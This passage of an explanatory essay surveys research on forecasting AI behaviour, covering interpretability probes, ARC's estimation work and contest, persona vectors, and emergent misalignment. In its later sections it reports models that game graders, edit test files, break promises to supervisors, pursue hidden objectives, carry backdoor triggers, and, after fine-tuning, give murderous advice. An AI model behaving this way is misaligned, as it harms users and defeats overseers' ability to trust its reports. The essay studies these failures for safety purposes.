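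DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features help recognise harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differ from the training examples. The features did worse than a linear probe, the same simple tool that detected the backdoor in the code-writing models. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This result shows that dividing the model's internals into labelled features first didn't help with this task. It doesn't show that the internals are useless for prediction, because the better-performing probe also uses them. AI Frontiers presents the result as one more failure of interpretability, but Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour methods that look for patterns across many neurons.

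Labelled features can also make a weak explanation look convincing. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines why GPT-2 small sometimes fails at the task with two names. The model failed on 93.3 percent of 45 prompts that mentioned keys, but on only 7.5 percent of the others. A sparse autoencoder seemed to explain this, because a feature for a different meaning of the word became active on the prompts about keys. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five random seeds, the failure rate on these prompts stayed between 75 and 93.3 percent. But the feature most closely associated with failure kept changing, and the original one ranked first in only one run. Someone could have forecast the failures knowing only that the model struggles with prompts about keys, and the feature explanation added nothing reliable to that knowledge.

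Proposing such explanations is becoming easier. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that AI agents built on strong language models usually suggest well-grounded roles for the parts of a circuit. They are worse at testing these suggestions, because they plan incomplete experiments or write code that fails. Barez and colleagues argue that human researchers also test explanations poorly, often judging them by whether they seem plausible. Many of them assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, but hardly anyone has tested whether people could do the same safety task equally well without that understanding.

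## Can a model's average behaviour be calculated from its weights more cheaply than by sampling?

Circuit researchers look for explanations that people can read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is instead looking for a program that takes a network's weights and calculates how often the network will do a given thing, using less computation than testing it on random inputs would need.

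Sampling works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a model whose outputs go to a catastrophe detector, a second program that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester who didn't know the detector's structure would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. A tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in total.

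The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the other two hold in one in a thousand cases where the first does, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than if they were independent. Three million samples would almost certainly not reveal this, because they would contain only about three cases of the first condition. The tester therefore has to know enough about how the model and the detector work to be sure that the conditions are independent.

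ARC wants such estimates so that developers can train models to lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. It plans to search for the kinds of input on which catastrophes are most likely, and to adjust the model's weights to make those catastrophes rarer. Ordinary training can't do this for an event that never occurs in the sample, because nothing shows which way to adjust the weights.

### The matching sampling principle

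Averaging a network's output over N random inputs typically gives an error equal to the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √N. Reducing the error to ε standard deviations takes 1/ε² runs, so an error of 1 percent of a standard deviation takes 10,000 runs. ARC conjectures that a calculation from the weights can always do at least as well, given the right explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

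Let M be the network, θ its weights and π the explanation. In the simplest version of the principle, every network design has an estimation program G, and every choice of weights has an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that for every ε

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)].

E[M(x)] is the average output over random inputs x, and Var[M(x)] is the square of the outputs' standard deviation. G must be "mechanistic" and take no longer than about 1/ε² forward passes.

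In this version, the explanation π could simply contain the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into two parts, c and x. π is fixed, c is random, and G has to estimate the average over x for that c. An explanation of reasonable length can't list the answers for every c, so it has to describe how the network works.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that G deduces the average from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In ARC's extreme example, the inputs are strings of n bits, and the explanation suggests an average output of 0 but gives no other information. G runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. G's estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, which for n = 100 is less than 10⁻²⁸, because it has no structural reason to assume that the other inputs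 behave like those hundred. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but G can't give the right answer without it.

This discipline is also a weakness, because an incomplete explanation may make G's estimate badly wrong with no outward sign. With sampling, by contrast, we can estimate the likely size of the error from the samples themselves.

Rule 30, the cellular automaton with no known shortcut, shows that an average can be easy to deduce even when single cases are not. Flipping the colour of the cell above and to the left of a new cell always flips the new cell, so flipping the starting cell n places to the left of a position always flips the cell at that position n steps later. All possible starting rows therefore form pairs that differ only in that starting cell, and exactly one row in each pair makes the later cell black. We can deduce,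 without running the automaton, that a random starting row has exactly a 50 percent chance of making a given cell black at step 1,000,000. For the particular starting row with one black cell, the only known way to find that later cell's colour is to run the automaton.

ARC believes the principle because an average rarely has a surprising value without a cause. Suppose a network turns 100 bits into a 0 or a 1, and a rough calculation gives an average of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap that large can't be an accident, so something in the network must produce it. Perhaps several parts reuse the same bits, and the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation then specifies the ten bits, and G checks the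 1,024 combinations.

If there is time for only 512 runs, G should check 512 combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. This is only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that G can match sampling. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The conjecture would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies, without having them play.

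ARC expects the explanations to be in a formal language and thinks they could be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. Only G needs to be able to use them. A person who relied on G would learn how often a behaviour occurs, which is statistical understanding. But because G would calculate that frequency from the network's mechanism rather than its past behaviour, they could recalculate it for a new mix of inputs.

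### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's main method so far is cumulant propagation. It sends a summary of the whole distribution of inputs through the network's layers, instead of sending inputs through one at a time.

For example, a very small network might have two independent inputs, each drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Each input passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each result has a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. A neuron in the next layer adds the two results. Their means add, and because they are independent, their variances add too. The sum therefore has a mean μ of 0.798 and a variance of 0.682, which is a standard deviation σ of 0.826. The neuron then applies another ReLU, which changes nothing because the sum is never negative, so the true mean of the output is also 0.798.

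A program that tracks only means and variances has to assume some shape for the distribution. If it assumes a bell curve, the mean after the ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 0.798 × 0.833 + 0.826 × 0.250 = 0.871,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. This estimate is 9 percent too high. A bell curve with this mean and variance has about 17 percent of its area below zero, and the ReLU would raise all of that to zero, but the real sum has nothing there to raise.

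The real distribution is lopsided, with a hard edge at zero and a long tail to the right. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe such features. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures lopsidedness. A bell curve has zero for the third cumulant and all higher ones, and the cumulants of independent quantities add. Here the third cumulant is 0.326 for each ReLU output and 0.653 for their sum. Dividing by σ³ gives the skewness s, which is 1.16. The leading correction to the estimate is

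−(s/6) × μ × φ(μ/σ) = −0.039,

which brings it down to 0.833 and cuts the error by about half. A sampler would need about 130 runs to do as well as the uncorrected estimate, and about 570 to match the corrected one.

The corrections are smaller in wide layers. When a neuron adds 256 such outputs instead of two, the sum has a skewness of only 0.10. A bell curve therefore approximates it much better, and a program loses less accuracy by leaving out the higher cumulants.

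In real networks, the program must also track how neurons vary together, which those in the same layer tend to do because they read the same inputs. For a layer of 256 neurons, it tracks 256 means and a 256 × 256 table of covariances, which describe how pairs of neurons vary together. Including third-order terms adds 256³, or about 17 million, numbers for triples. The program can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes all these numbers, but it has to approximate the effect of the ReLU. Wu and colleagues do this by replacing the function with a sum of polynomials.

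### Networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks without a language model's special parts. They gave the networks random weights, as before training. Their program uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over inputs drawn at random from a bell curve, whereas earlier theory mostly described average behaviour across all possible random weights.

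For a network of width n (n neurons per layer), sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can do it in time proportional to n/ε². At a width of 1,000, this is a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and for polynomial operations in place of the ReLU, and it requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as the width grows. The constant factors get worse with depth, so the theorem doesn't establish how wide a network has to be before cumulant propagation is faster.

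They then measured how much arithmetic the programs saved on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions needed about a thousandth as much arithmetic as sampling for the same accuracy. With four hidden layers, the reduction was usually 10- to 100-fold. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the programs often take more time to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

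The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeded 3, so that the average output became the probability of passing the test. They compared their method with sampling that used similar compute, which allowed 5,695 samples. If an event has a probability of about 1.8 in a million, that many samples will miss it 99 percent of the time, giving an estimate of zero. If it appears once, the estimate is about 100 times too high. At such probabilities, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 percent, and it outperformed every other method tested until the event was nearly a hundred times rarer.

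But this kind of rare event is well suited to calculation. In a wide random network, a neuron's value roughly follows a bell curve, so its mean, variance and skewness largely determine how often it exceeds 3. A model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains a certain phrase is different, because its behaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't reveal what it does when the phrase appears. The experiment shows that calculation can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling when the rare cases can be extrapolated from the common ones.

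Wu and colleagues also tried training on calculated averages, which include a rare disaster in proportion to its probability and severity. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running either on any input. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the competition site AIcrowd opened a contest for better estimation programs. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate each final neuron's average output within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

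The score measures efficiency by multiplying the mean squared error by the share of the budget used, or by a set minimum share if the method uses less than that. Lower scores are better. Stopping early doesn't improve plain sampling's score, because halving the number of samples doubles the squared error.

The networks in Phase 1 had a width of 256 and 32 hidden layers, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In these networks, doubling an input doubles the output, so an entrant can average over the input's length exactly and only has to sample its direction. One published entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), replaced random directions with a fixed set spread very evenly. This cut the squared error to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, from 6.5 × 10⁻⁷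 for the contest's own sampling reference. The entry's score, which also counts unspent budget, was 4.2 times better than the reference's.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, compiled by the participant jamesrahenry from entrants' write-ups, explains why cumulant methods did badly at this depth. An error in a layer's estimated means passes to the next layer at almost full size, so errors accumulate over 32 layers. Tracking higher cumulants barely helped. One team found that the gain from ARC's third-order program fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

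Correcting a program's intermediate errors can even make its final answer worse. In an update, jamesrahenry describes an entrant who replaced the estimated variances in a finely tuned program with the true ones, which made the final answer 8.5 times worse. The program's other constants had been compensating for the wrong variances. Someone who saw only the program's good final estimates could easily have concluded that its estimates for the middle layers were right too.

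Calculation still helped when combined with sampling. Team Puffi, one of the entrants, used cumulants to estimate the averages at the ninth layer, compared them with the sampled averages there, and used the difference to correct the final sampled result. This cut the final error by about 18 percent.

These comparisons cover only published methods. AIcrowd rescored the entries, and two implausibly accurate ones disappeared from the public leaderboard. The new leader had less than a quarter of the squared error of any published entry, but its maker hadn't explained the method.

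For Phase 2, AIcrowd increased the networks' width from 256 to 1,024 and reduced the number of hidden layers from 32 to 16 to give cumulant methods a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n and cumulants up to order K, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. The new dimensions make L/n eight times smaller, which for third-order cumulants should lower this upper limit by a factor of 8³ = 512.

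The change reversed the result, at least among publicly described methods. 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that a cumulant-based entry scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. In Phase 1, entrants' published improvements to sampling had made it about seven times better. If they helped as much on the new networks, the cumulant method would still be about 30 times better than the improved sampling.

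| Networks | Layers ÷ width | Ahead on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256, 2 layers (Wu and colleagues) | 0.008 | Cumulants, by about 1,000 times |
| Width 256, 4 layers (Wu and colleagues) | 0.016 | Cumulants, by 10 to 100 times |
| Width 256, 32 layers (Phase 1) | 0.125 | Improved sampling, among published entries |
| Width 1,024, 16 layers (Phase 2) | 0.016 | Cumulants, by about 200 times in 504aldo's entry |

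504aldo's figures also show how much the higher cumulants reduce the error. ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, had a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third cumulants cut this 88-fold, to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and adding an approximation to the fourth roughly halved the remaining error. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted arithmetic, so much of the work went into finding a way to store the same information that required less arithmetic. The AI model Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

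The approximation to the fourth cumulants multiplies the covariances by one number per layer. 504aldo fitted these numbers to eight example networks without knowing why the rule works. In its guidance on a separate prize for the best idea, ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants. Fitted constants may not work on other kinds of network, and they don't explain why the rule works.

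504aldo's results come from the public leaderboard on 10 September 2026, where the entry ranked tenth of 139. They are not final. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and AIcrowd decides the prizes by running each team's chosen program on networks that no entrant has seen.

Large language models are shallow by the measure in the table. One with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01. But this ratio describes a single forward pass, and a model reuses its weights for every token it writes. ARC expects the calculation to be much harder for networks that reuse their weights, even when the weights are random, because repetition lets complicated structure arise by chance. It thinks a method for random recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly, might be a large step towards a general one.

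### Trained networks

None of these results carries over directly to a trained network. Cumulant propagation assumes that the distribution in each layer is close to a bell curve and that the low-order cumulants describe most of its difference from one. Training can produce patterns that show up only in high-order cumulants.

Suppose 20 neurons each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, but after training the number of −1s is always even. Any 19 of them behave exactly like independent coin flips, so only a cumulant that involves all 20 can show the pattern. A layer of 256 neurons contains nearly 3 × 10²⁹ possible groups of 20. No program can check them all, so it needs some indication of which group to check.

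ARC proposes collecting this information, which it calls "advice", during training. A second program would follow the training run and update the explanation each time the weights change, so it would never have to decipher a finished network from scratch. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each training step is an inductive step. If the second program took as long as the training itself, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

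Moving from one case to the next is still mostly a plan. ARC reports substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights. For these networks, the advice is a set of tables that describe the network as a polynomial, and the remaining problem is to find a fast enough way to sum an infinite series built from those tables. Another idea is to describe a trained network as a random draw from a more structured distribution of weights, which would amount to compressing the weights. ARC doesn't think this works as stated.

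AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, shows how far there is to go. One such task is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. When ARC released the collection, the largest network its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but failed to understand it.

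### Hidden structure and unknown inputs

Cryptography gives reason to doubt that an explanation can always be found. Under widely accepted assumptions, a programmer can obfuscate a program, rewriting it so that it does the same thing but no feasible computation can work out how. Since a neural network can imitate any logic circuit, someone could hide an obfuscated program in its weights. ARC proved a result of this kind in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, about a game where an attacker gives a function a secret trigger and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it appears. If the attacker may use any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defender can always succeed.

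ARC again relies on the advice. Whoever obfuscated the program started from a readable version, and an explanation that followed the process from the beginning would include that version. This reply is reasonable for a developer who controls the whole training run, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, or a regulator who has only the developer's word for what happened. ARC accepts that G may have to rely on advice it can't verify. An estimate based on false advice would be worthless, whereas a regulator can check a sampled estimate by drawing new samples.

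Obfuscation is also less of a problem for estimating averages than for finding individual inputs. A model that helps to build a weapon only when it sees a secret 12-token sequence might store only a one-way scrambling of that sequence, as websites do with passwords, so that nobody can recover it from the weights. A program that detected this arrangement could still calculate that 12 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of matching. The model would still be dangerous even though the estimate was correct, because anyone who knows the sequence can type it in.

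So the answer depends heavily on which inputs the average covers. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until early 2025, described several obstacles to its programme in a series of posts that year. One is that a language model's behaviour depends on countless regularities in the world that it learned from its data. An explanation of why the model behaves as it does would also have to account for those regularities, which don't follow from any mathematical description of the network. Wu and colleagues list a closely related problem among their open questions. Their inputs come from a bell curve with a known formula, but the requests people send to a chatbot have no formula, only examples. A program that estimates the average over future requests from those examples relies on the same assumption as sampling, that future requests will resemble the examples.

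The catastrophe detector has a similar difficulty, because even a perfect calculation gives only the probability that the detector will output 1. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could find harmful outputs that the detector classifies as safe, and says it has a separate plan for this. Until that plan works, training a model to lower the calculated probability could also teach it to produce harmful outputs that the detector misses.

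## What can be foreseen from a model's goals and dispositions?

The chess program in Erik's reply to Peter Park was AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. Nobody can predict its next move without running it or an equally strong program, but anyone who knows how well it plays can foresee that it will beat an amateur.

The two forecasts differ enormously in difficulty. Under the chess rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

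1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a lead of 1,600 points, that is 0.9999. Someone with an even chance of guessing each move would get 40 in a row right about once in a trillion games.

The result is easier to predict than the moves because many sequences of moves lead to a win. If the opponent does something unexpected, the program changes its plan but still works toward checkmate. A forecaster's mistakes about the moves accumulate, but the program corrects for most events that could make the forecast of the result wrong.

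People who take Dennett's intentional stance predict a system's behavior by assuming that it will do whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs. Dennett used the example of a chess computer. In principle an engineer could predict its move from the voltages in its chips, but a human opponent does much better by working out which move would be good for it. This method predicts single moves only if the forecaster can find the good move, so against a much stronger program they can predict only the result of the game.

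Even that forecast fails if the system isn't good enough at pursuing its aim. In a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, so a prediction that it would win every game would have been wrong 845 times. The forecast can also fail in unfamiliar situations. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program that normally beats professionals, by slowly surrounding its stones in a way it failed to recognise. And if a system has several aims, knowing them all doesn't reveal which it will follow when they conflict. For example, a language model that tends to finish its tasks and keep its promises may be given a task it can finish only by breaking a promise.

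Another of Park's readers pointed out that people predict one another's behavior from goals, habits and knowledge all the time. Park agreed, objecting only that such goals are hard to read from a system's internals.

### Reading a trait and turning it up

Describing a model as honest or power-seeking claims a functional understanding of it, which leaves open how its parts produce the behaviour. Researchers can still test such claims by examining the model's internals. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) prompt a model to be honest or dishonest and record its activations, the internal numbers at a given layer. They then look for a direction, a list of weights that separates the two groups of activations. The simplest method is to subtract one group's average from the other's.

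For example, suppose a layer has three numbers, which average (2, 1, 0) for honest answers and (0, 1, 1) for dishonest ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0, −1). To score a text, researchers multiply its activations by these weights and add the results, so the honest average scores 4 and the dishonest one −1. A new text with activations (1.5, 3, 0.5) scores 2.5, which is closer to the honest average. To make the model more honest, they can add half the direction to these activations, giving (2.5, 3, 0), and let the later layers continue from there.

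The honesty direction distinguished honest from dishonest answers in new examples with more than 90 percent accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, the largest model studied assigned the highest probability to the right answer 29.9 percent of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest score on a truthfulness direction raised accuracy to 69.8 percent. Changing the model's behaviour was harder. Adding a fixed direction to a smaller model raised its accuracy from 35.9 to 42.4 percent. Computing a new direction for each question raised it to 54.0 percent but took more than three times as much computation.

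A direction that accurately detects a trait may be of little use for changing it. When Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding a direction for how desirable a situation is, the most accurate one barely affected what the model wrote, because it had picked up something that accompanies the concept without driving the behaviour. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a similar result for personality traits. Readings can also raise false alarms, as when an indicator of immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless answer.

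In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks, who co-wrote the study, defends its focus on large-scale patterns by noting that models often keep their overall behaviour even after whole layers are removed.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for such directions, which they called persona vectors. Given a description of a trait, such as flattery, their method generates instructions that encourage or discourage it, collects the model's answers under each kind, and subtracts one set's average activations from the other's.

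In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried this on 53 traits in two models. They added each vector at increasing strengths, and a language model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the trait. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits rose clearly, 24 were already strong and one didn't respond. Exaggeration and making up facts were among the traits that rose most, while traits of a diligent assistant, such as resourcefulness, hardly moved. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since a trait that starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points.

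Success with single vectors was a poor guide to their joint effect. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, adding both vectors at once. In 40 pairs, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when each vector was added alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits had responded well separately.

Changing one trait can change another. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that pushing one model towards conscientiousness moved its activations away from refusing harmful requests. Someone reasoning from the meaning of the word would probably have expected the opposite. In *PERSONA* (2026), making a model more nervous also made it somewhat more careless. *VSPO* (2026) adds that the effects can depend heavily on how researchers build the vector used to change a trait, where they add it and how strongly.

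Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same size, which would have shown how much of each effect was specific to the trait. One of the two models they tested also scored the answers, including its own.

### Different goals, same behaviour

The main objection to predicting a system's behavior from its goals is that several goals can fit everything it has done. In one experiment, researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. The program seemed to be pursuing the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right.

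More evidence of the same kind can't solve this problem. Suppose an observer thinks "get the coin" and "run right" are equally likely goals. Both goals would produce the same behavior in every training level, so watching another thousand levels leaves the odds even. A single level with the coin somewhere other than the right would be far more informative.

This problem is more serious in language models. During reinforcement learning, a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

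In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could uncover a goal of this kind. They trained a model on documents about supposed errors in the programs that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited other errors described in the documents, though training had never rewarded it for doing so. Anyone who knew the model's goal could have foreseen this behavior, which would not have appeared in a list of its trained habits.

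Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. Those three used features from sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the contest doesn't show how much they could have learned from the weights alone.

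### Telling reward-seeking from service

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to make the two goals lead to different actions. They trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 invented documents each, including news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing Python code) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how models behave.

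Both copies then wrote code. If the first used comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap of 40 percentage points would show that the model leans towards the grader. A negative gap would show that it leans towards users.

Højmark and colleagues first tried giving each copy only one group's preference, but the models assumed the other groups shared it. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and chose the answer that would look good.

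To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, although less than it had before that training. They attribute this to weak training rather than to a fault in the method. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

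They then measured preferences at four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the model's preference for the grader grew during training, while its preferences between other groups, such as users and leadership, changed little.

The most striking results concern honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The invented documents said either that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

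| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model usually keeps its promises when the grader rewards honesty, but someone who knew only that would badly misjudge what it does when the grader rewards finished work. Knowing that the model follows the grader is enough to predict its behavior correctly in both cases. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

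Højmark and colleagues also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The invented documents didn't mention this trick. Learning to cheat had raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These measurements agreed with Redwood's earlier, independent impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily.

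The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have the goal of satisfying the grader or may not have learned what the documents say. Researchers have to name the rival goals beforehand, so the test may miss a goal they didn't name.

### Emergent misalignment

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Although nobody had planted a goal in the model, it then praised the Nazis and told a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. It gave such answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of a larger set, while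 the original model almost never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The team made the discovery by accident while testing how accurately models describe themselves. They became suspicious when this one rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a preregistered survey also failed to predict the result.

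They found that becoming harmful in general is a more stable and efficient way for a model to fit the training examples than becoming harmful in one field. But in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an update on the same work, the researchers penalised a model for changing its behaviour in other fields, and it gave bad medical advice while answering general questions normally. Two models can therefore give the same bad medical advice and behave very differently on other questions.

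Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, offered an explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot plays the character of a helpful assistant, and training on bad code changes that character. Someone who secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be an odd character, rarer in the text the model first learned from than someone who is generally malicious.

This explanation came after the discovery, but it has since passed a test. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless, nonpolitical facts about a person's tastes and life that together fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views. A theory that models learn only the habits in their training examples would not have predicted this.

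In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice or code. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and strengthened each in turn. The one that most strongly affected misalignment is active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

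The feature could also give an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0 percent on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared on the test only when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The increased activity was therefore a sign that more such data would cause misalignment, but it didn't show that the model trained on 5 percent bad data was itself dangerous.

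Wang and colleagues had an easier task than someone looking for unknown misconduct, because they already knew what the models did and had prompts that brought it out. To rely less on this knowledge, they tried ranking features using only the training data. The toxic feature and three related to sarcasm were in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have become suspicious, but would still have needed to work out which of the 100 mattered.

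A single direction also oversimplifies the resulting behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models on eight kinds of bad behaviour and finds that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can differ quite a lot in how often they show each kind. Wang and colleagues also found that their models trained on bad code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

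Researchers can partly predict which questions will bring out the bad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on each test question before the harmful training. These activations predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation across questions in how well the model answered after the training. The researchers needed the trained model's scores on some questions to predict its scores on the others, so the method can't yet forecast the effects of training that hasn't been done.

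### Looking inside for the difference

In reply to the objection about goals, defenders of interpretability argue that two models can act alike while computing different things. If only one of them works out what the grader will reward, researchers might see the difference before it affects behaviour.

Some evidence for this comes from leading models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal direction representing the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model had apparently been using that information, and nobody could have established this from its answers alone.

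But internal evidence is open to a similar objection. Researchers find a direction from labelled examples, and several properties may coincide in all of them. For example, Zou and colleagues' honesty direction might have tracked only whether the prompt had told the model to be honest. They showed that the direction also responded when a model lied because the situation gave it a reason to, but illustrated this with only a few scenarios. Tests like these can rule out alternatives that someone has thought of.

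The results so far support the reply for goals that researchers already suspect and that are active while they are monitoring the model. A dormant goal may leave no trace in the activations. Evans described a model trained on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained poison. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, which few testers would have thought to mention, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

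Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations in words, which could reveal goals that nobody has thought to look for. These descriptions have uncovered information that the other model was hiding, but some were made up. Evans thinks the method may recognise a malicious trigger once it is active, but is less hopeful that it can find one beforehand.

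## What can be foreseen from records of past behaviour?

Developers who can't find a dormant goal inside a model can still run the model many times and count how often it misbehaves. This requires no theory of the model's goals or parts. But they can learn little about rare failures, even from a very long record.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails with the same small probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large enough to push this chance below 5 percent, a clean record would be surprising, so testers who get one can rule out such values of p with 95 percent confidence. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

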